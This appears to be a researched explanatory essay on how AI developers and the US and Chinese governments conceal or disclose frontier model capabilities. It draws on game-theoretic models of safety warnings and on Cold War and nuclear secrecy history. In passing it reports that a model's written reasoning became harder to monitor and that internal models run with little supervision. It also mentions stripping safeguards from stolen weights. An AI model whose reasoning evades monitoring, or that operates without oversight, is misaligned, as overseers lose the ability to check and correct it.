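# Secrecy and public disclosure of frontier AI capabilities in US-China competition

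## What can be kept secret about an AI model

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and both governments regard those models as a source of economic and military strength. A company that trains a new model has to decide how much to tell outsiders. Companies sell some models from the day they announce them, but keep others internal for months or release them only to approved users. Governments also have to decide how much to disclose about the AI they use in defence, diplomacy and intelligence, and each tries to work out what laboratories in the other country have not announced.

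### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, draft contracts and look for security flaws. Developers train the model by having computers adjust a vast set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The weights are stored in a very large computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards.

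Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead. Customers send requests over the internet and pay by volume. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, for example, lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it produces. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Restricted access is a middle course in which the developer gives a model only to chosen organisations but tells the public that it exists.

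A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, covering its test results, known risks and safeguards. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. This doesn't require access to the weights, so even a model offered only through a paid interface can be copied to some extent.

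### The main laboratories and agencies

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest publicly available models. OpenAI released its latest, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public, but security teams must apply for the advanced hacking abilities of a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Google's current generation is Gemini 4. Elon Musk's xAI and Meta also build large models.

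The Chinese field has more companies. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, discusses the model developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai. Tencent and Huawei sell AI services through their cloud businesses, and Huawei also accounts for about half of the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in China.

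The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for national security risks before release. Companies take part voluntarily, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The Defense Department is a customer of these companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A new CIA unit reportedly briefs American laboratories on where Chinese AI work is advancing or struggling, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026). In China, the Ministry of State Security handles civilian intelligence, the Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, and the Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. The People's Liberation Army is interested in military uses.

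### Four layers of secrecy

A developer or a government can keep four things about an AI model secret: that it exists, how capable it is, how it was made, and what people use it for. They can hide one of these and reveal another. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) wrote more generally that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees.

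A company can hide a model's existence most easily while the model is still in development. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release, according to AI Frontiers, and for much of that time a company can say nothing about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new training run among the business secrets that disclosure could reveal to competitors.

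A company can choose how much to disclose about a model's capabilities, and how precisely. It can publish exact benchmark scores, or say only that an internal model is well ahead of its public ones in some field, such as cyber-offence. It can also announce a capability without releasing the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model performing at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before it intended to release the model.

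A developer can keep secret both its methods for making a model and the model's weights. Methods are knowledge that people carry with them, and Bostrom pointed to staff and interns who change jobs as an important way it spreads. Weights are a file, so a thief needs to get into the right computer and copy it. A thief can take one without the other. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, which would help a competitor but would not let anyone run OpenAI's systems.

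How a model is used can stay secret even when the model itself is publicly known. An intelligence agency may buy the same product as a law firm and hide only the tasks it sets. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards in their diplomatic, intelligence and security work. Companies also have reasons to conceal how they use their models. Anthropic has disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" late in its development, but a fuller account of what such models do and how little supervision they have could reveal proprietary workflows or attract regulators.

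The effects of openness depend on what is disclosed. Bostrom expected that open science and source code would narrow the gap between competitors, making it harder for a leader to slow down for safety. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and societies prepare, and help a government see when to step in, but might also intensify the race.

However, disclosures about one layer, such as how models are used, can give clues about another, such as what they can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal work, competitors may infer that its internal models have become useful for AI research, and speed up their own research.

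### An example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows that a company can publish a lot about what a model does while keeping secret how the model was made. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI learned this only during development, because a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. The card also reports unwelcome results, including that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

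The card's section on data and training consists of a few general sentences. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" that it had filtered, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The section omits the size of the model and of its training data. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes how it encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights and limits who can access them.

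European law requires slightly more disclosure. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, lists the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". This is the highest of three bands and has no upper limit, so a competitor learns little more than a minimum. OpenAI also selects the top band for images, audio and video. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that any laboratory can download.

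### Who hears a disclosure

A developer usually has one audience in mind when it publishes something about a model, but the others can read it too.

| Audience | What a disclosure may lead it to do |
|---|---|
| The rival state | Fund a faster programme, build defences, or tighten its own secrecy |
| Rival laboratories | Bring forward their next model or change research direction |
| Defenders | Patch the software that a new model can attack |
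| Customers | Buy, switch supplier, or wait for the next release |
| Investors | Put in money or take it out |
| Allies | Ask for access, or look for a supplier that will not cut them off |
| The home public | Trust the developer more, or press for regulation |

The conflict between warning defenders and alerting rivals has received the most formal attention. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, from which defenders learned that they had flaws to fix and competitors learned that a model able to find those flaws existed. Competitors also respond to weaker signals. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

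The abilities that make a government want to restrict a model are often the ones that allied countries need for defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes this case about automated discovery of software flaws. It recommends that governments publish their criteria for restricting a model, arguing that unexplained restrictions push users towards rival suppliers. It also recommends that developers keep access open for allied cyber agencies and incident responders even when they close it to others.

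A company can limit who knows about a model by briefing a regulator in confidence or by giving access to a few trusted users. But each additional recipient could leak the information, and a rival may still notice unusual activity.

### Why AI is unlike a secret weapon

A frontier model's capabilities are harder to keep secret than a new state-funded aircraft, because private companies build the models, largely with money from investors and customers, and have to show what they can do in order to sell them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, is an advertisement that includes benchmark scores, endorsements from a trading firm and a legal software company, and the price. Its tables compare Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's models score higher on some tests. An analyst in Beijing can use a public page like this, rather than espionage, to work out roughly how the American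 laboratories rank.

Anyone with an account can then check the claims by testing the model on their own problems, whereas foreign observers of a missile parade cannot test the missiles. But buyers cannot test everything a model can do. At launch, the public version of Astra refused advanced hacking tasks such as writing a demonstration attack, while testers who ran it without its usual safeguards broke into hardened web browsers. Companies still advertise abilities that most of their customers cannot use. OpenAI published the browser result, and Anthropic prints cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 on the page where it sells Fable 5.2.

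Private ownership also makes it unclear whether a company or its government is speaking. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If that view persists, Beijing may see a company's product launch as a statement about the United States government, whatever the company meant.

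The US government may not know much about the models inside American AI laboratories. In August 2025 AI Frontiers described policymakers as "flying blind" about them. A researcher from Georgetown University's CSET, a think tank on security and technology, told Congress that the government has two critical interests, protecting the companies' trade secrets and monitoring what they build, and can pursue both at once. The government has little need for such monitoring with a conventional secret weapon, because it ordered the weapon itself.

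Developers face commercial pressure to show what their models can do. But once a model can do much of the work of AI research, its developer may earn more by using it privately than by selling it, since selling it would give competitors the same help.

### What each side hopes to gain

For the American laboratories, secrecy mainly protects lead time. Chan judged in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by several months or more, so keeping a method secret for half a year is valuable. Secrecy about weights guards against outright theft. AI Frontiers observed that a thief would have to steal an internal model to reach the frontier, because a model already on sale is months old. Secrecy also helps governments on both sides preserve surprise, since an attacker can use a software flaw found by a model only until the defender patches it.

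Chinese laboratories have less of a lead to protect, but some may have other motives for secrecy. Chan lists chip smuggling and distillation among the likely reasons they have kept close to American laboratories. A laboratory that relied on either would have reason to hide how it made its model, even while releasing the weights.

American companies that sell closed models earn far more direct revenue, according to Chan, while Chinese companies that release open weights gain users and influence abroad. American researchers also recognise some of the Chinese companies' published research as real innovation, which weakens the charge that Chinese progress is all copying. Either government might also want its rival to know about a capability as a deterrent, though the rival can then start preparing for it.

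Openness also gives defenders warning and builds trust. A developer can give defenders early access to a model with new hacking abilities so that they can repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures build trust by creating a record that outsiders can use to check a company's later claims. They propose that developers publish short summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. California's SB 53 already requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to submit a summary every quarter.

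## When hiding a capability pays and when revealing it pays

A state can deter a rival only with a weapon the rival knows about, but revealing the weapon lets the rival start working on a defence. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this trade-off for clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once a rival knows of them and can counter them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may stop working completely once the enemy learns of the flaw and can repair it.

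### Which capabilities a state can afford to reveal

Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry gives states reasons to reveal some clandestine military capabilities, which earlier scholars mostly assumed states would keep hidden. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival would struggle to counter it. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that a state with several ways of doing the same thing can lose one and still do it, and that some weaknesses take much longer to repair than others. A software fix may need only a few lines of code, while changes to physical equipment can take years.

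*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes two American decisions from the 1980s, one to hide a capability and one to reveal it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing for interfering with Soviet command systems. Washington kept quiet about it because it had no substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which showed that Moscow's account was a lie. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have needed an expensive overhaul of their procedures and encryption to stop the interception.

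American submarine tracking is a more useful case, because Washington made different choices about the same capability at different times. In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because it believed the Soviets could easily adapt. John Walker's spy ring inside the Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of their ability to track the submarines, and this time admirals discussed it openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviets would have great difficulty building quieter submarines. Long considers the disclosure fairly effective. He quotes a former American policymaker who wanted to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb, although this is better evidence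 of what Washington intended than of how Moscow reacted.

Green and Long's reasoning suggests that a government could reveal an AI model's general ability to find software flaws, but should keep secret the specific flaws it finds in a rival's network. The rival could patch a flaw within days if it learned of it. The general ability is harder to counter because the rival can't repair all its software at once.

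Holmes (2020), a naval strategist who reviewed Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, similarly suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while withholding the missile's technical details. But Green and Long point out that a rival is likely to dismiss a bare claim, and a demonstration may show the rival what to fix. Proving an AI capability is hardest when the model is not on sale, because foreign analysts can't test it.

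Revealing a capability can also help others build it. Allison and Herzog (2020) raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long. The two conditions in the original article offer some protection, since a state that reveals only what it could replace also loses less when a rival copies it. But the conditions mainly concern countermeasures, and a capability that is hard to counter may still be easy to copy. This matters a great deal for AI because a rival laboratory can adopt a new training method rather than defend against it, or put more money into a line of research that it now knows is productive.

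### Selective disclosure and the stealth aircraft

Governments can usually reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study for a Washington defence think tank, examines how states choose what to reveal, and when, to influence a rival. They use speeches, parades, arms shows, supposedly leaked news stories, and objects placed where foreign satellites will photograph them. Some of these displays are misleading. At a 1955 aviation parade, the Soviet air force flew its few Bison bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger.

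Mahnken proposes that before revealing a capability, a government should ask how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how quickly and at what cost the rival could counter it. The government should also ask how soon it could produce something better. The last question is particularly relevant to AI laboratories, because a company with a stronger model already in training risks less by publicising its current one than a company with nothing to follow it.

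For years, the United States disclosed some facts about its stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, and kept others secret. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported on stealth research in June 1975, about a year after it began. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing the technology but did not disclose any aircraft. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983. The Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988, twelve days before displaying the larger B-2 bomber.

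For most of that period, the Soviets knew that stealth existed but lacked the details they needed to defeat it. According to Green and Long, the Pentagon also allegedly fed them false information, using a file French intelligence had obtained on what the KGB was trying to learn about Western technology. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to plan research on countering it, but the agency saw no evidence of a working countermeasure.

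Stealth also put pressure on Soviet spending. Mahnken reports that the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. This left less money for offensive weapons, which was one of the programme's aims. It is harder to say how much of this spending disclosure caused, because the aircraft was officially secret for five of those years and the Soviets had always spent heavily on air defence.

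American officials timed the announcements partly for domestic political and budgetary reasons. Brown spoke during a presidential election campaign, partly to answer criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling another bomber, the B-1. The F-117 would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused its predecessor of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election to make its announcement. A foreign analyst who treated either announcement purely as a message to Moscow would have misread it.

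Secrecy also had drawbacks. Security measures added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2. In 1986 the United States held back the F-117 from use against Libya because the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal it. Forces may also fail to learn how to use a secret weapon. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French army developed in such secrecy in the 1860s that it had little effect in the war with Prussia.

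A state can also reveal something to make a rival waste money. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile, both very expensive, to counter high-flying, high-speed American aircraft. The United States was really developing these aircraft, but it cancelled most of them before they entered service. The bombers it did field attacked at low altitude, where both Soviet weapons were of little use. The United States has also tried outright deception. In missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984, officials planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close enough, so that the test would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for officials to try this. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosives but made the target easier for the sensors to find, then reported a success. Soviet leaders took such tests seriously because they believed in American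 technological superiority, and the Defense Department abandoned the deception partly because exposure would have damaged that belief.

Mahnken doubts that the United States could repeat this strategy against China. The Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of the American one, so Washington could provoke expensive competitions and win them even when it spent more than Moscow. China can afford to respond, so an exaggerated announcement about AI might lead it to build a larger research programme rather than a wasteful one.

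### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Long and Mahnken both prefer revealing capabilities in peacetime. On International Security's podcast, Long argued that revealing a weapon to end a crisis may gain a government only a couple of years. Unless the government also secures a lasting settlement, its rival can repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and raise the dispute again.

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024) see more use for disclosing capabilities during a crisis. Their Center for Strategic and International Studies report, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, presents a mathematical model of bargaining between two states and identifies three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational.

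A much stronger state can reveal a capability instead of threatening force directly. The weaker state may have underestimated the gap, and correcting its estimate does less damage than fighting. This works only if the weaker state's intelligence services notice the disclosure and understand it, so Jensen and colleagues recommend backing it up with diplomacy. Their example is a standoff in which China tests a new missile rather than sending more ships against the Philippines.

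When the two sides are about equal, a state can reveal a capability to restrain a rival that is taking dangerous risks. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, for instance, the United States might demonstrate a hidden technology rather than send aircraft carriers, giving Chinese leaders time to reconsider. American officials would need to know a great deal about those leaders to predict whether the demonstration would calm or provoke them.

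A state can also reveal new weapons to compensate for performing poorly in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect this of Russia, whose forces did worse in Ukraine than many foreign governments had predicted. Conversely, if Chinese leaders conclude from other wars that American weapons are overrated, they have less need to reveal their own and can continue modernising in secret.

The Taiwan and South China Sea examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. Long's objection still applies, because in two of the three situations the main benefit is time to negotiate. The objection is strongest for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which rely on flaws that a rival can repair, and weaker for AI that plans logistics or analyses satellite images, where there is no single flaw to repair.

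### When a safety warning alerts a rival

AI laboratories often have a different reason to disclose a capability: they have found something dangerous and want others to fix it. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview prompted Ding's model, which examines what happens when a rival also learns of the disclosure.

In the model, a laboratory has proof of a danger, such as its AI's ability to break into widely used software. The laboratory knows how advanced its research is, but outsiders do not. It also knows what preparing a warning would take, including checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. It decides whether to publish the warning. If it does, defenders patch their software, and a rival laboratory chooses between keeping to its schedule and speeding up its own research, which Ding calls "pursuit."

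A laboratory's warning proves to its rival that a danger exists. It also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. If the laboratory is ahead but the rival can still catch up, the rival gains more by hurrying. But proof of danger also makes hurrying riskier, because an accident would hurt both laboratories. The outcome depends on six quantities, and the values below give a simple example.

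| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the laboratory is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
| K_H | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | What a less advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning (all costs from 0 to C are equally likely) | 8 |
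| b | The laboratory's reward for warning, including the benefit it gets from safer software | 2 or 3 |

If q is no higher than u, the rival never responds to a warning by speeding up. If q is higher, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability x = b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

In the example, b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. A reward of 2 therefore gives x = 0.5, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

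The rival can't do better by always responding the same way. If it ignored every warning, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above the rival's 50% threshold for speeding up, so ignoring them would be a mistake. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2, its whole reward, and would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would be speeding up unnecessarily.

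When the rival speeds up half the time, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 from pursuit, so it warns only if it would lose less than 1 by preparing the warning, which happens 12.5% of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5 from pursuit and warns 18.75% of the time. Together they report 15% of dangerous findings. Each kind of laboratory issues half of the warnings, and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

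Now suppose a government subsidy raises the reward from 2 to 3. Laboratories then report 22.5% of their dangerous findings, up from 15%, and the probability of pursuit after each warning rises from 50% to 75%, so total pursuit is 2.25 times as high. The rival still believes any given warning has a 50% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss the faster race.

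Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on how much patching helps. In Ding's own illustration, patching lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. With those figures, warnings in the example above reduce accident risk when the reward is 2, but at a reward of 3 the harm from pursuit exactly cancels the benefit, even though laboratories report more. This problem doesn't arise without a subsidy, because a laboratory that would warn only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it will stay silent if it expects the warning to do more harm than good.

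#### Confidential warnings

Ding also considers a laboratory that can warn defenders without the rival finding out. Such a private warning reaches fewer defenders, so it brings a smaller reward. The table applies Ding's formulas to the same example, with a reward of 1.8 for private warnings in the last column.

| | Public only, reward 2 | Public only, reward 3 | Public reward 2, private reward 1.8 |
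|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings reported | 15% | 22.5% | 23% |
| Rival's belief that a public warner is advanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Public warnings followed by pursuit | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to pursuit | 7.5% | 16.9% | 1.9% |

The private channel produces slightly more reports than the subsidy, with about a ninth as much pursuit by the rival. Some, but not all, advanced laboratories now warn privately. If they all did, the rival would learn to ignore public warnings, and advanced laboratories would then prefer to go public for the larger reward. The rival therefore has to speed up in response to public warnings just often enough to make these laboratories indifferent between warning publicly and privately. Because the public reward is only slightly larger, a small risk of pursuit is enough.

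This result depends on nobody leaking the private warning. If a regulator instead made laboratories publish every dangerous finding, advanced laboratories could no longer hide their status by staying silent. The rival would correctly infer a 60% chance that a laboratory reporting a danger is advanced, and would speed up after every report.

#### When a lead is too large to challenge

All of this assumes the rival can still catch up. If the leader's advantage were unbeatable, news of its progress would discourage the rival, since more spending would win it nothing. Advanced laboratories would then want to advertise their progress rather than hide it. Ding cites separate work by Kocourek and Kováč, and by Shao and colleagues, on companies that announce research breakthroughs for this reason. Chan estimates that Chinese models trail by several months or more. Chinese laboratories could probably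 still hope to close that gap, so American announcements seem more likely to speed them up than to make them give up.

Ding's assumption about danger may fit two companies better than two states. Proof that an AI system can break into important software may make a company worry about an accident but make a military want the system. In Ding's model, the military's reaction would lower u, the belief at which the rival speeds up. In the example, with a reward of 2, lowering u from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the chance of pursuit from 50% to about 71%.

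The model would also be hard to check against events. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A researcher would have to compare what a rival did with what it had already planned, and separate faster research from purely defensive steps such as giving security teams more access.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

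Ding's model concerns a single warning, but laboratories and governments also watch each other continuously. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that can each move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that taking fewer precautions could win it the race.

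Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified this finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Competitors who learn that they are close have more reason to take risks, while those who learn they are far apart may have less. Openness about capabilities would therefore be most dangerous when the most advanced American and Chinese systems are about equally capable.

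Espionage can change the size of a lead as well as reveal it. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a race model in which a large lead makes the leader secure enough to spend more on safety. Spies tend to reduce the lead and increase hostility between competitors. But the essay warns that secrecy may make AI systems more opaque, and that measures against spying could backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects.

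Nobody has tested Ding's model or these race models on data about American and Chinese laboratories. The models also leave out much of what makes the real decision difficult. A laboratory has to consider its customers and investors as well as its rivals, and a government may want it to stay silent when it wants to advertise. Chinese laboratories also compete with one another, so an American announcement could affect each of them differently.

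Rivals might try to slow a race by agreeing on limits, but each would need to check that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that the difficulty of checking compliance is the main obstacle to such agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but the more they see, the more they learn about how to attack or outcompete the country they are inspecting. States can reach an agreement only if some level of inspection reveals enough to reassure one side without endangering the other.

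*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder than others to inspect without exposing unrelated secrets. If a military technology looks like its civilian counterpart, inspectors need to look more closely to find violations. If it is also deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, a close look exposes many other secrets. AI seems to have both problems. The same model can repair a bank's software or attack a power grid, and an inspector checking a data centre to see which it was doing might also learn about the laboratory's methods and customers.

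### Signalling restraint

A leading state may also want to reassure its rival about how it would use a capability. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, considers a future in which the United States has, or seems about to have, AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Its rivals might then attack first, so the paper examines how Washington could persuade them that it would not use AI that way.

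A simple promise would not be enough, because an aggressive government could make the same one. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that a rival believes because they would be damaging for someone bluffing. A government that mobilises troops in a crisis, for example, accepts a burden that a less determined government might avoid. A president could also publicly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the commitment would damage the country's reputation.

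Patell and Guest give two reasons such signals may fail for very powerful AI. The possible gains from breaking the promise could be far larger than any loss of reputation, so an aggressive government might accept the disadvantages of appearing restrained until it had the capability. The government's intentions could also change. A rival might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what the current one would do with so much power.

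They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival even if it later wanted to. Other options include hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, internal rules on how the government may use AI, and instructions to respect sovereignty, written into the documents that describe how models should behave. Some of these measures would require technology that doesn't yet exist. A rival would also need a way to check the measures, which could give it the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

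Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where the rival is uncertain. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can provide such an overwhelming advantage, that the United States is close to achieving it, or that Washington would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually. The United States would then only have to reduce their fear enough that a preventive attack no longer seemed worth the risk.

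## Nuclear weapons, from wartime secrecy to published reports

The early history of nuclear weapons shows what rivals did when scientists and governments hid a dangerous technology, lost control of it or described it in public. Enough American and Soviet records are now open that historians can usually establish who knew what and when.

### Physicists try to censor themselves

In December 1938 scientists discovered that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared such a reaction for more than five years. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs Szilard's attempt to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing research on it.

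When Szilard raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely, so he considered it cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard considered it cautious to assume one would happen. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on fission in Paris, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

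The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Szilard persuaded Fermi to ask *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a more practical plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the authors would share manuscripts with laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

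Joliot-Curie and his two collaborators refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop industrial nuclear power. They also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news release had wrongly stated that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the same discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

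On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

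Self-censorship worked better in spring 1940, as Germany was overrunning France. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior Columbia colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi kept it secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publication might have changed the course of the war, although Germany never made a bomb a high priority.

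That June, *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb fuel. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before publication. A committee he led showed the sensitive ones to a few researchers and planned to have them published later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government.

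### What Soviet scientists inferred from the silence

Censorship hid particular results, but it also made it easier to guess that a secret project existed. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin. He was right to infer a secret project, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Flerov also had a personal reason to notice, because American physicists had not responded to his own discovery about fission. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet programme, as recalling that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

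It is less clear whether Flerov's letter changed Soviet policy. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow already had better evidence. In October 1941 a Soviet agent had passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did not act on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police and intelligence, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after separate information about German work arrived.

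### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed weapon designs from the Los Alamos laboratory. Another physicist there, Theodore Hall, and a machinist, David Greenglass, also supplied information. None of the three knew that the others were spying. Soviet officials received the plutonium bomb's design from two separate sources, which reassured them that it wasn't American disinformation.

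Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the Manhattan Project's security was meant to guard against more than foreign spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its huge budget. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which reports this argument, suggests that hiding the project from politicians may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet agents.

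Secrecy hampered the Soviet programme too. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the stolen reports but could not tell his colleagues about them. Instead, he dropped hints in seminars about promising lines of research, which the other physicists had to investigate for themselves (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

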